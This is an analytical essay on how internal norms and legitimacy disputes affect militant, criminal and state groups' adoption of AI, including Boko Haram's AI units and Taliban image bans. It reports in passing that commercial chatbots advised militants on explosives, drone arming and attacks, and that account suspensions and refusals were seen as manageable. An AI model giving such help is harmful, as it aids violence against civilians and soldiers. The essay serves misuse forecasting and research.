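# How Internal Norms and Legitimacy Disputes Affect the Adoption of AI by Militant, Criminal and State Adversaries

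## Why misuse forecasts need to know what hostile groups allow

Militant groups, criminal networks and hostile state bodies all have rules about which tools their members may use. Some are set out in religious rulings or military orders, while others are informal and show only in what members mock each other for. When a new technology arrives, members argue over how these rules apply to it, and the argument can speed up its adoption or delay it for years. Since about 2023, they have argued about artificial intelligence (AI).

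The arguments matter to anyone who makes a misuse forecast, which is an estimate of how likely people are to use AI to do harm, how soon, and how severe the harm would be. AI companies need these forecasts to decide whether to release a system, and governments need them to decide what to guard against. Forecasters have to estimate whether a hostile group will use a tool that it could use, and when.

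Drones show that hostile groups do not always use the technology available to them. In 2016 and 2017 the Islamic State, the jihadist movement that then held territory in Iraq and Syria, fitted weapons to shop-bought drones and reportedly carried out more than a hundred drone attacks in Iraq in one month. European Union officials warned repeatedly that European cities might be next. Drones became cheaper, and terrorist propaganda often spoke of using them against Europe. Yet David Wells, the independent expert who worked on the Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* (2025), found that terrorists in or targeting Europe had still not taken them up. A forecast based only on availability would have been wrong for eight years. Wells attributes this mostly to cost, unreliability, the risk of detection and the prevalence of lone attackers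 and small cells. None of those is a rule against drones, so a group's failure to use a tool does not by itself show that the group prohibits it.

### The tools

Most of the AI at issue is general-purpose AI, which learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many different jobs. Large language models work with text: they answer questions, translate, summarise and write computer code. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Image and video generators turn a written description into pictures or footage, including footage of an invented newsreader.

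Developers release AI models in two main ways. Users reach a closed-weight model through the developer's own service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone can download and run a copy. Safeguards are developers' measures against harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and watching for suspicious accounts. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor how those copies are used or withdraw them.

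### From a capable system to harm

Between the existence of a tool and an injury to somebody, several things have to go right for the adversary, meaning the militant group, criminal network or hostile state body that may use AI to do harm:

1. Capability: a system exists that can do the harmful task, or a useful part of it.
2. Access: the adversary can get hold of that system.
3. Choice: the adversary decides to use it.
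4. Competence: the adversary uses it well enough to make a difference.
5. Harm: the attack, fraud or campaign succeeds, and people suffer for it.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a short formula for misuse risk from earlier work. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm occurs if somebody misuses it. The second factor covers both whether an actor can get the capability and whether it chooses to misuse it. Murray and colleagues' own method is more detailed, and estimates how many actors attempt a given kind of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely each stage of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. An adversary's choices affect the first two estimates. Murray and colleagues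 ask the experts making those estimates to consider how AI raises the scale of attacks and whether it entices less skilled people. They do not ask about rules inside the group.

Developers concentrate on capability and access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the usual procedure, in which developers test a model on tasks that stand in for dangerous abilities. If the model does badly, they would typically argue that misuse is implausible and that the model needs no special protection. If it does well, they try to block bad actors' access by securing the weights and adding safeguards in training and deployment. This focus is sensible, because a company can control what its model does and who reaches it, but has very little influence over what jihadist scholars think of chatbots. However, the resulting forecast leaves out whether a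 hostile group would allow its members to use the model.

Misuse forecasts overlook what groups allow, and this is easiest to see in how AI developers describe the people they worry about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every such description from the published safety policies of twelve developers. Amazon's policy describes "a non-subject matter expert", and that of the start-up Magic describes a talented undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Four policies, including Nvidia's, describe nobody. Zhang proposes replacing these descriptions with a profile of six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time horizon. Each has graded tiers; money, for instance, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million.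 The profile is clearly more precise, but all six attributes measure a group's means. Two groups with equal means would receive the same profile even if one forbids its members to use chatbots and the other trains them to do so.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a model's score on hacking tests is a poor guide to risk unless one also knows whether attackers will adopt the model. They list four things that drive adoption: lower costs, larger scale, ease of use for beginners, and a better chance of slipping past defences. Their example is phishing, in which deceptive messages trick people into giving up money or passwords. Language models seemed to meet all four conditions, yet the two researchers saw little adoption at the start of 2025. Perhaps writing the email was never the hard part. Or perhaps outsiders had misjudged what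 scammers want, since Cormac Herley had argued in 2012 that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. Those adoption rates are now out of date, but the example still shows that an adversary can have its own reasons for passing over a tool that looks ideal from outside. The list of drivers leaves out one possible source of such reasons, the adversary's rules and beliefs about what is proper.

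Whether a group chooses to use AI deserves more attention as capability and access stop being obstacles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offered 368,944 text-generating models and 100,333 text-to-image models on 26 May 2026. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones. A forecaster can therefore treat capability and access as nearly certain for translation, propaganda or routine coding, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether a group wants the tool and can use it well. Capability and access still matter a good deal for the most dangerous tasks if only a few closely guarded systems can help with them.

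### Norms, and who has the standing to set them

A norm is a shared rule about what members may or should do, whether written, preached or enforced by ridicule. Harmouch (2026), in an article republished by *Asia Times*, describes one that is forming on social media channels linked to al-Qaeda, where some posts argued that anyone who relied on AI for religious research showed ignorance and weak religious knowledge. A norm differs from a preference because breaking it brings reproach. A cell that avoids drones because they keep crashing has a preference and will change its mind when the drones improve, but a cell that avoids them because a respected scholar has condemned them may still refuse to use them.

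Norms mainly affect members' choices, by reducing how many are willing to try a tool and how often each one tries it. They can also reduce competence, since a group that discourages experimentation will have few practised users if its leaders change their minds. A rule about permissible targets limits harm even when the tool works perfectly. Norms sometimes encourage use, as when a preacher makes a tool a duty, and a forecaster who treats them only as restraints will miss this. Often a norm lengthens the adoption delay, the time between a tool becoming available and a group using it regularly, without preventing adoption.

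Whether members obey depends on legitimacy, the belief among members, supporters or rivals that a group or act is rightful by the standards the group claims. The Islamic State based its authority on its claim to be a caliphate, a state under a single ruler of all Muslims. Supporters who accept that claim have a reason to follow the group's rulings that jihadists who reject it lack.

A legitimacy dispute is an open argument, within or around a group, over whether a tool or practice is permitted. Harmouch describes a short one that began in June 2025, when *Voice of Khorasan*, an English-language magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch, told readers that learning about AI was an individual religious duty for every Muslim. Jihadist ideologues often apply that legal category to fighting in defence of Muslim land. Other jihadist groups reportedly ridiculed the claim, and the foundation behind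 the magazine withdrew the religious label but kept the practical guidance. Anyone who tracked only the doctrine would have recorded a retreat, although readers could still follow the same advice.

That episode began in a branch, and it matters a good deal where in a movement a rule or a violation starts. The centre is the leadership and official outlets that claim authority over a movement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, al-Qaeda's leadership vetted would-be recruits comprehensively and accepted smaller numbers to preserve secrecy. The periphery consists of the affiliates, unofficial media outlets, supporters and contractors who act in a movement's name with loose supervision. After gunmen killed more than 130 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Islamic State supporters passed around a bulletin in which an AI-generated newsreader celebrated the attack. The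 German broadcaster DW reported in July 2026 that supporters also run channels about using AI on the messaging service Telegram.

An affiliate is a group or person formally tied to a central organisation but running its own operations. The United Nations reported in July 2025 that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, used AI tools to translate its messages. Broekaert and Clarke, two analysts of jihadist groups, call both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State highly decentralised. In such movements, some parts may use AI while others do not, and a ban from the central leadership may affect only those who heed it.

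### Where authority comes from

Militants, criminals and state forces answer to different authorities. Militant groups claim to serve a scripture or a cause, so a member who wants a new tool may have to show that the text allows it or the struggle needs it, and a rival can attack the group by arguing the opposite. The cause may be secular, and the authority may be something other than a person. The loosely organised far right, for example, may have no leadership to consult, and the Council of Europe's report notes that innovation there can come from the bottom up.

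Profit and reputation are the main standards in criminal networks, where no religious scholar decides whether a fraudster may use a language model. Criminals buy from, sell to and recruit one another, so they need partners to think them competent and trustworthy, and contempt from peers can cost them money. The pursuit of profit also gives them a stronger incentive to adopt whatever works. CSIS judges that terrorist groups are generally less capable than sophisticated criminal organisations that pursue only money, because terrorist groups often lack technical expertise, discipline and specialists.

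State bodies run on a chain of command. Superiors can ban a tool and soon afterwards require it, punishing disobedience in either case, and the state can supply money and staff that a small militant cell would struggle to find. This makes it easier for forecasters to find the formal rule but harder to predict its reversal. The categories of state, militant and criminal adversary overlap in practice. States hire contractors with commercial loyalties, and terrorist groups borrow fundraising methods from organised crime, so a single operation may be subject to more than one set of rules.

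### Competing explanations

People who study hostile groups explain their uptake of technology in broadly three ways, and each implies a different forecast.

One view is that members of hostile groups will always use a technology that gives them a real advantage, even if their preachers object, and that the preachers will eventually accept it. Boko Haram, the insurgency in northeast Nigeria, seems to support this view. Most public attention has gone to its hostility to Western education, which Bukar, Hoechner and colleagues call "apparent" in *Is Education Haram?* Yet *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports former members saying that the group began using AI years ago, for combat as well as daily business. Only a year earlier, *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025) had described militants as experimenting with AI without being sure what to do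 with it. If the view is right, a forecaster can treat a group's choice to use AI as nearly certain and concentrate on capability and access. The view would be hard to defend if a group with the means, the skill and an obvious need abstained for years because of a rule.

The opposing view is that a group's norms determine how it adopts AI. Harmouch finds that the Islamic State, which built its project on holding and displaying a caliphate now, treats AI as something to master at once, while parts of al-Qaeda's following, taught to expect a war lasting generations, also ask whether the technology changes the nature of war. In 2025 a pro-al-Qaeda foundation published six consecutive instalments of translated Western writing relevant to that question. Harmouch concludes that organisational culture may shape which tools each movement adopts next, and for what purposes. If so, two groups with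 equal means will behave differently, and a forecaster needs to know their doctrine. Harmouch's evidence supports only a mild form of this view, however, because both movements already use AI for many of the same practical purposes, and the clearest difference so far is in how they talk about it.

CSIS takes the third position, that organisational capacity decides whether a group adopts a technology. It argues that terrorist groups are usually conservative and short of money, expertise and safety, and that a failed experiment can be fatal to them. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, because they work. On this view, adoption depends on a group's adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility it needs to take up an innovation. What looks like a principled refusal may be a shortage of people who could make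 the technology work. Al-Qaeda's long attempt to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons fits this account well. The group had clearly chosen to pursue these weapons, since it recruited scientists and built laboratories, but it still failed to acquire them.

AI complicates the argument that capacity determines adoption, since CSIS itself says one of AI's greatest benefits to terrorists is that less-trained people can do work that once needed experts. If the capacity a group needs keeps falling, that argument and the argument that groups always adopt useful technology will both predict wide adoption fairly soon. Norms would then be the main remaining reason for one group to lag behind another with the same tools. The informative cases are therefore those in which a group had the means and motive to adopt a technology but a rule hindered it, or a rule permitted adoption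 but the group didn't adopt it.

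## What counts as adoption, and what else explains its absence

Deciding whether a rule has kept a group from using AI requires agreement on what counts as using it. In ordinary usage, a fighter who asks a chatbot one question and a leadership that pays for accounts and trains staff have both "adopted" AI. Researchers who studied militants in 2025 and 2026 reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other, and much of the disagreement comes from this loose use of the word.

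### Four degrees of adoption

Adoption has four degrees. In a trial, individuals use a tool on their own initiative. Tolerance means that leaders know about these trials and don't stop them. Endorsement means that leaders approve the tool, usually in a ruling, speech or magazine article. Institutional use means that the group assigns staff and money to the tool and sets rules for it.

Trial use is the easiest to document, because people who act alone get arrested and investigators search their devices. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, lists three cases from that year. AI played a part in planning an explosion in Las Vegas in which a man died by suicide. A 16-year-old who carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to prepare and to draft his manifesto. A New York suspect arrested for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks told investigators that AI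 had helped him make it. Wells doubts that at least two of the three were terrorism and describes each as the act of an individual, so the cases are not evidence of what any leadership allowed.

Counts of plots have the same limitation. *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal staff, 2026) reports that the analysts Broekaert and Webber found a significant increase during 2025 in documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools. That matters to the police, but some increase was likely anyway, because as people replace web searches with chatbots, those planning attacks will too. A suspect's chat history then reveals about as little about a group's policy as a search history did.

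Tolerance is much harder to see, because the evidence for it is usually the leaders' silence. Wells notes that supporters, rather than the Islamic State's official accounts, produced most of the AI-made images, videos and translations of the group's material. This was tolerance if the leaders knew and said nothing, but only a trial if they didn't know. An outside observer would see the same posts either way, and would need somebody from inside the group to say which it was.

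Endorsement is usually public but can involve little commitment. A magazine can tell its readers to learn about AI, as *Voice of Khorasan* did in 2025, without spending anything on training them. Institutional use costs money and tends to last, because it can continue after any one skilled member dies or defects. Forecasters should worry most about this degree of adoption, which a group may have good reason to hide.

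Groups do not have to pass through the four degrees in order, and a group can be at different degrees for different tasks. It might have a staffed unit that uses AI to plan operations while its preachers still argue about AI-made images. A forecaster who reads that a group "uses AI" or "has been slow to adopt AI" therefore needs to ask which members, tasks and degree the writer meant.

### The case that militants have been slow

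In September 2025 Wells judged that militants' use of generative AI remained "largely ad hoc and experimental". His evidence was mostly about propaganda. The AI-made news bulletins of March and May 2024, which jihadists also disputed on religious grounds, did not become a routine format, and militants still made most of their material with conventional audio, video and image tools. Far-right extremists used AI imagery more widely, though AI content appeared in only about 2 percent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. Wells saw little sign that terrorist material online had surged or that AI had made it more persuasive.

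Wells then compared terrorists with organised criminals, who had taken to AI much faster. Fraudsters were using fabricated voices and video, criminal markets were selling language models without safeguards, and people with modest skills were committing cybercrimes that had once been beyond them. He used the comparison to test his list of possible inhibitors, three of which are practical. The first is a shortage of skills or resources, but many AI tools are free and easy to use. The second is successful countermeasures, but content moderators are unlikely to be blocking AI-made propaganda when they fail to keep conventional propaganda off the same platforms. The third is old or hierarchical leaderships that fail to see the point of the technology, but long-established, hierarchical crime groups have used AI successfully.

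That leaves two explanations, and Wells does not choose between them. Militants have ideological constraints that criminals mostly lack, and militants may also have gained little from AI so far. He suggests that groups in the regions worst affected by terrorism may find their existing methods good enough.

Comparing militants with criminals cannot show whether militants have been slower to adopt AI because of scruples or because it is less useful to them. A fraudster earns more by sending more convincing messages to more people, which AI does very well, but a group that wants to raid a military base has no equally obvious use for extra messages. This difference in usefulness could by itself explain why criminals adopted AI sooner.

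Some terrorism researchers are sceptical on broader grounds, partly historical. Terrorists have been early adopters of new means of communication, from the popular press to livestreaming, because publicity is one of their main aims. They have been conservative about weapons, and many attackers turned to knives and vehicles while governments worried about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The sceptics think language models help a militant write, translate and look things up faster but don't give him abilities he could not have got in other ways. CSIS likewise expects the change to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. The sceptics also note a risk particular to religious movements, which is that supporters who prize scripture and learned scholars may think less of a group that relies on software for its message.

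These arguments are mainly about how much AI changes terrorism, not how many groups use it or how seriously. A group can build AI into its daily work and benefit only modestly.

### The evidence from Boko Haram

The best evidence of institutional use is *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a report on Boko Haram's use of AI that the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published on 10 July 2026. The title quotes a former commander. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram. They came from both rival factions formed by the movement's 2016 split: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS).

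Former members of both factions described specialist AI units that worked behind the front line. Their members queried commercial systems, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, managed accounts and paid subscriptions, and trained commanders. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the teams had between five and 20 people.

Outsiders did much of the early teaching. Islamic State operatives began training ISWAP in about 2023, in person and online, and supplied laptops and subscriptions. One session brought together some 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) reports a former commander's account of dozens of members gathered round a big screen while foreigners they called "the white guys" showed them how to use chatbots.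 Former JAS members said their faction was also trained, but through different jihadist contacts. The two factions were enemies but had similar arrangements, which suggests that the idea did not depend on one leader's enthusiasm.

They used the tools mostly for practical problems. In the podcast discussion *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said that fighters who captured unfamiliar weapons used to wait for contacts abroad to identify them, but commanders now ask a chatbot. Former members also described using AI to improve explosives and review failed attacks. One told Juelich that the group once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and that it learned with AI's help when 20 would be enough. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former ISWAP member recalls that fighters saw motorcycles jump over bridges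 in a film, asked AI how to do it, and practised until they could cross the trenches around military bases.

Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. They passed questions up to commanders or unit members, who sent back answers. Juelich said on the podcast that only mid-ranking commanders and above had access, and that the group has similar restrictions on phones and the internet, because it relies heavily on coercion and does not trust its foot soldiers. This is a norm in the full sense, since it clearly separates those who may use the tools from those who may not. The leaders imposed it because they thought the technology valuable, not because they disapproved of AI.

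The systems also gave members wrong answers. Some people died in experiments with explosives, although Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the fighters had carried them out badly. AI companies' safeguards led to refusals and suspended accounts, which former members described as manageable. They regarded a shortage of people skilled in using AI as their main limitation.

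### How far to trust it

Ingram, a former US State Department counterterrorism official, cautions in *The Handler Was the App* that the findings rest on testimony, without server logs or forensic evidence, and do not prove that the fighters became measurably more lethal. Former members may exaggerate how sophisticated their old group was, or credit AI with an improvement that came from practice. The motorcycle riders, for example, also trained for the jump. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They were well placed to know about AI units, but they were also more likely than most members to be enthusiasts.

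The existence of the units and the training is quite credible. Juelich interviewed people about twice each on average, so she could go back over their accounts, and members of rival factions described much the same organisation. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Graig Klein, who studies jihadists' use of AI at Leiden University, said that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. Claims about battlefield results are much weaker. According to HSToday, Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Yet ASIS International quotes a passage from the report that says several AI-assisted improvements together enabled coordinated drone attacks on several sites, which none of them would have allowed alone. Interviews of this kind cannot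 establish that the improvements had this effect.

News accounts also disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal puts them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 says the most recent were in mid-2025. Chow, writing in July 2026, says Juelich held them over the past year, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. Juelich said on the podcast that her interviews "cover" 2023, 2024 and the first part of 2025. That most naturally means the period her interviewees talked about, and Small Wars Journal probably mistook it for the dates of the fieldwork.

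The period the report covers matters most to a forecaster, and the evidence for its last months is thin. eNCA says only one former militant could speak about AI use as late as 2025, and ASIS International says most of the use dates from 2024. The report therefore describes what two factions were doing about two years before it appeared, with systems that companies have since replaced. It can't show whether present safeguards would stop them or how much further the units have taken their use of AI.

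Even so, Juelich's interviews change how one should read Wells. If the former members are right, ISWAP had already put commanders through organised training, and both factions were using AI in their operations, by the time Wells described adoption as ad hoc. He had counted public cases, most of them trials or the work of supporters, while Juelich's interviewees described private, institutional use. Wells's account of propaganda can stand, but his broader conclusion that terrorist groups had adopted AI slowly is wrong for at least one important movement.

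The two sides are closer on how much difference AI makes. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, told Byman and colleagues that she sees improvements of 5 or 10 percent, perhaps 20, in some activities of some groups. These figures are impressions rather than measurements. Juelich agreed that the gains so far are mostly in efficiency, though she thinks small gains can accumulate until a group can solve a problem it previously couldn't.

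### What public channels miss

Researchers learn most of what they know about militants' technology from what militants post online. France 24 notes that, until recently, experts had mostly inferred AI use from traces in forums and Telegram groups, and had concluded that it was largely for propaganda. Experts relying on these sources were almost bound to reach that conclusion, because propaganda has to be public to work, whereas a militant who asks a chatbot about a captured rifle has no need to post about it.

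Groups also have reasons to keep quiet about using AI. A unit that depends on commercial accounts would lose them if the companies could identify it, and a commander who boasts about a new method helps the army prepare for it. Juelich pointed out that unofficial media outlets and online supporters have less to hide. The visible part of a movement may therefore say much more about AI, in praise or condemnation, than the armed part. She mentioned a controversy among online supporters, some of whom said AI was un-Islamic because developers had trained it on Western voices and faces. Analysts took such disputes as one explanation for slow adoption, but Juelich found no comparable reluctance overall in the Boko Haram camps.

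Restricting AI to certain members also hides its use, even from people who reach defectors. A researcher who spoke only to former ISWAP foot soldiers might reasonably have concluded that the faction did not use AI, since most of them were not allowed to. Juelich, who had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, said that getting people to talk still took a great deal of trust-building.

Other sources could fill part of the gap. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that the relevant information is scattered across companies that can see suspicious user behaviour, intelligence agencies with classified reports, and researchers with interviews. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives would combine it. Until something like that exists, a lack of public evidence that a group uses AI should only slightly lower a forecaster's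 estimate of the probability that it does. The reduction should be larger for propaganda, where use would probably be visible.

The opposite mistake is to assume that other groups resemble Boko Haram. ASIS International quotes Juelich's report as saying that similar training has "likely reached other affiliates" of the Islamic State. That is a sensible inference from how the Islamic State shares skills, but still an inference. Bacon, who had recently returned from Mogadishu, thought that al-Shabaab was somewhat behind.

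### Four reasons for not using a tool

When a group really does not use a tool, its members may not find it useful, may be unable to use it, may not know what it can do, or may not be permitted to use it. Only the last of these reasons is a norm, but all four can look identical from outside at any one time. To tell them apart, an observer has to watch what happens when circumstances change.

A group that finds a tool useless will know about it, may well have tried it, and will have dropped it without much argument or reproach for the members who experimented. Bacon's comparison of two propaganda operations illustrates this. Al-Shabaab already produces material that works in four main languages, for audiences it knows well, and did not need AI to change that. The Islamic State's Afghan branch wants to reach new audiences in new languages, and has turned to AI more often. If al-Shabaab's reason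 is lack of need, it should avoid AI mainly in tasks it already does well, and start using it once losing media staff or seeking a new audience creates a need. A group with a principled objection would also avoid AI for tasks where it would obviously help.

A group that is unable to adopt a technology leaves different evidence, such as failed attempts, requests for help, and complaints about the lack of skilled people. It then adopts the technology soon after trainers or equipment arrive. Boko Haram in 2023 partly fits this description, and al-Shabaab may fit it now. Al-Shabaab's members are learning to use drones from instructors who trained with the Houthis in Yemen, and Bacon doubts that any organisation can easily absorb two new technologies at once. More money would not remove this limit, so a list of the group's resources would not reveal it.

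If people are unaware of a tool, none of them will have tried it, ridiculed it or ruled on it, and a demonstration should produce quick uptake. The commander who described the workshop to Juelich said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo, and by 2024 his movement was using chatbots for a wide range of tasks. Wells thinks familiarity partly explains why terrorists took up cryptocurrency later than experts had expected, when ordinary people were also slow to use it. Generative AI had hundreds of millions of users by the time he wrote, so ignorance of its existence was already a poor explanation for most groups' failure to adopt it, though older leaders may still not know what it can do.

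A prohibition is the most likely explanation when members know about a tool, could use it and want to. The expected signs are open argument about the tool, concealment and punishment of its use, and more use in private than in public. The strongest evidence is a change in behaviour after a new ruling or a new leader, while the group's money, skills and tools stay the same. Doctrine is also a much better explanation than capacity if one faction uses AI while a rival with the same phones and the same sort of recruits condemns it and abstains.

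Some rules exist for practical reasons but are easy to mistake for moral ones. Bacon reports that al-Shabaab monitors its members' use of phones and the internet because an unprecedented pace of American air strikes has made detection so dangerous. Members are formally not permitted to go online, but leaders would have little reason to keep this rule if the strikes stopped or if members could use a tool offline. A ruling that AI is sinful would survive either change. The reason leaders give for a rule therefore helps predict how long it will last.

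Leaders may also misstate their reasons for not using a technology. A group that cannot make it work has an incentive to claim that it objects on principle, since that looks better than admitting failure. The reverse also happens, when a leader who privately thinks a tool is improper tells impatient commanders that it is too risky or expensive. What the group does after it acquires the means to use the technology is better evidence than either statement, so studying the group at a single point in time, however closely, will seldom show why it has not adopted the technology.

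### Islamic State's drones as a comparison

Drones are a useful comparison because religious objection is unlikely to explain any delay in adopting them. The Islamic State showed aerial footage from its drones in propaganda videos from 2014 onwards, and its leaders are unlikely to have advertised drones they thought improper. The group also plainly knew about the technology and found it useful for reconnaissance. JISS (2025), an Israeli security institute, describes its use of commercial drones in Syria and Iraq for both reconnaissance and bombing.

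The bombing campaign of 2016 and 2017 nevertheless began about two years after the first videos. In the meantime, the group held cities, had money and controlled workshops. The most likely reason for the delay is technical, since flying a camera is much easier than turning a consumer drone into a dependable weapon. Need may also have contributed, because the battle for Mosul began in October 2016 and a besieged force had more use for cheap air attack than an advancing one. Neither explanation involves a norm, so the case gives a rough idea of how long a well-resourced group can take to weaponize a tool that nobody has forbidden.

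ISWAP later had a similar experience. The Cipher Brief's *The Islamic State in West Africa Province Is Growing in Strength* describes a period when the faction flew drones for surveillance and to help ambush Nigerian troops, with guidance from the Islamic State's core. Former members told Juelich that ISWAP had long tried to arm its drones, searching the internet and getting foreign help, but that AI finally supplied the specific answers it needed. The group tried repeatedly, had outside help and succeeded once it had the missing knowledge, as one would expect if it had been willing but unable.

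The Cipher Brief also reports that ISWAP had so far "eschewed" complex drone attacks in cities and crowded civilian areas. The faction may have been unable to carry them out, or it may have had a rule against harming civilians that applied to all weapons. Only the rule would be a norm, and it would restrict targets rather than the use of drones. An observer could tell which explanation is right by checking whether the faction also avoided attacking those places with weapons it had already mastered.

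The drone programme also gives a rough benchmark for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Islamic State operatives were training ISWAP by about 2023, and most of the use that former members described took place in 2024. The delay was one to two years, no longer than the Islamic State took to arm its drones. Software should be quicker to adopt than weapons because it needs no workshop or parts, so the comparison cannot rule out some resistance. But it gives no sign that a movement known for rejecting Western education hesitated for long over Western chatbots. A delay of one or two years in another group would not be evidence of a prohibition either. If a group with money, trainers and an obvious need still did not use AI after five years, a prohibition would be a much more plausible explanation.

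## Religious rules on images and the dispute over AI newsreaders

The effects of a prohibition are easier to study with images than with drones, which the Islamic State never seems to have considered improper. Many Muslim jurists have held that people may not depict living beings. Militants who share that view have had to decide in turn whether to allow photographs, television, video and, since 2024, AI-generated newsreaders.

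### The rule and its exemptions

The rule comes from hadiths, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad and his companions said and did. Several appear in Sahih al-Bukhari, the collection that Sunni Muslims generally rank highest. In one, image-makers will face punishment on the Day of Resurrection, when God will tell them to give life to what they made. In another, the Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas advises a man who earns his living from pictures to depict only trees and other things without a soul. In these reports, image-making is wrong because it imitates God's act of creation. Jurists also worried that people would come to venerate the pictures.

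Photography made jurists ask exactly what the hadith reports forbid. Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, a former grand mufti of Egypt, argued in the early twentieth century that a camera creates nothing and only fixes a shadow that already exists, much as a mirror holds a reflection. The same reasoning can also justify film and television. Abd al-Aziz ibn Baz, later the grand mufti of Saudi Arabia, disapproved of photographs of people but permitted them where there was a need, as with identity papers. A looser argument is that a picture is worth making if it benefits Islam, even if pictures in general are not. Militants can use this argument to defend making recruitment films.

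Not all of these arguments apply to AI. The camera argument doesn't cover an AI newsreader, because no one was filmed and the software generated a speaking human figure that never existed. Necessity is also hard to claim, since a voice reading over a page of text delivers the same news. That leaves the argument from benefit. An Islamic State supporter who had watched the group's filmed sermons and executions for years could therefore object to an animated newsreader without contradicting himself.

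According to another saying attributed to Ibn Abbas, the image is the head, so a figure without a head no longer counts as an image. Some jurists accept defaced or faceless figures on this basis, but stricter ones don't.

Governments of Muslim-majority countries mostly allow images of living beings. When the Taliban began to remove such images from Afghan television in October 2024, ABC News reported in *Taliban-run media stops showing images of living beings in some Afghan provinces* that no other Muslim-majority country had similar restrictions, not even Iran or Saudi Arabia.

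### The Taliban before and after victory

The Taliban ruled Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001 and have ruled it again since August 2021. *The Evolution in the Taliban's Media Strategy* (Mehran, 2022) recounts that during their first period in power they banned photography, television and music and dismantled the state television stations. Soldiers tore the tape out of cassettes and hung it on fences. A man from Herat told Mehran that he saw the morality police drive a young man slowly through the streets with videotape wrapped round his neck and body while they announced his offence through a loudspeaker. In 2001 the government also banned the internet.

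Some of the enforcers broke the rule themselves. After the regime fell, the photographer Thomas Dworzak collected retouched studio portraits of Taliban soldiers in Kandahar. According to Magnum Photos, the government had allowed passport photography again, and some members who came in for a passport picture also asked for a more flattering one, which studio photographers took secretly in the back room. The exemption for need thus gave members a reason to visit the studios where some of them broke the rule. An Afghan photojournalist interviewed in RFE/RL's *Taliban's 'Photo Ban' Will Be Impossible To Enforce, Afghan Photojournalist Says* recalled that the Taliban detained him several times for taking pictures, though some of their leaders apparently overlooked it.

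After the American-led invasion of 2001 turned the Taliban into insurgents, they became prolific film-makers. KPBS (2006) reported that by 2006 they were circulating videos of threats and beheadings, some of which came from As-Sahab, al-Qaeda's production house, with computer graphics and Arabic subtitles. Crisis Group's *Taliban Propaganda* (2008) describes a regularly updated website, magazines, audio cassettes and DVDs, with different material for foreign, local and Arab audiences. Later the Taliban used Twitter, Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok. Mehran found that they could release clips of civilian casualties before the coalition had written a press statement. Abdul Sattar Maiwandi, who edited the official Taliban website, made the argument from benefit in purely military terms, telling an interviewer that "wars today cannot be won without media". RFE/RL contrasted his remark with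 the movement's old bans on photography and films.

After retaking Kabul, the Taliban ran the state broadcaster and let some private television stations continue. Officials in some areas banned images of living beings before there was a national rule, according to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA. The supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, signed a morality law on 31 July 2024, and its Article 17 forbids the media to publish or broadcast images of living people and animals. CPJ's *Taliban bans television broadcasts and public filming and photographing in Takhar province* (2024) lists a penalty of up to three days in prison or whatever the prosecutor considers appropriate. In October 2024 the head of the state broadcaster told senior staff in Kabul that a phased plan to apply the law had begun.

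Some stations found ways to comply and stay on air. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Taliban implements ban on living beings in media* covers 12 videos that the private channel Mah-e-Naw posted on YouTube in the second half of that month, nine of which contained only text, graphics and voices. Another channel in Takhar province showed its name on screen while a narrator spoke. But the ban had closed at least 20 television stations by December 2025, according to the Afghanistan Journalists Center, a media watchdog.

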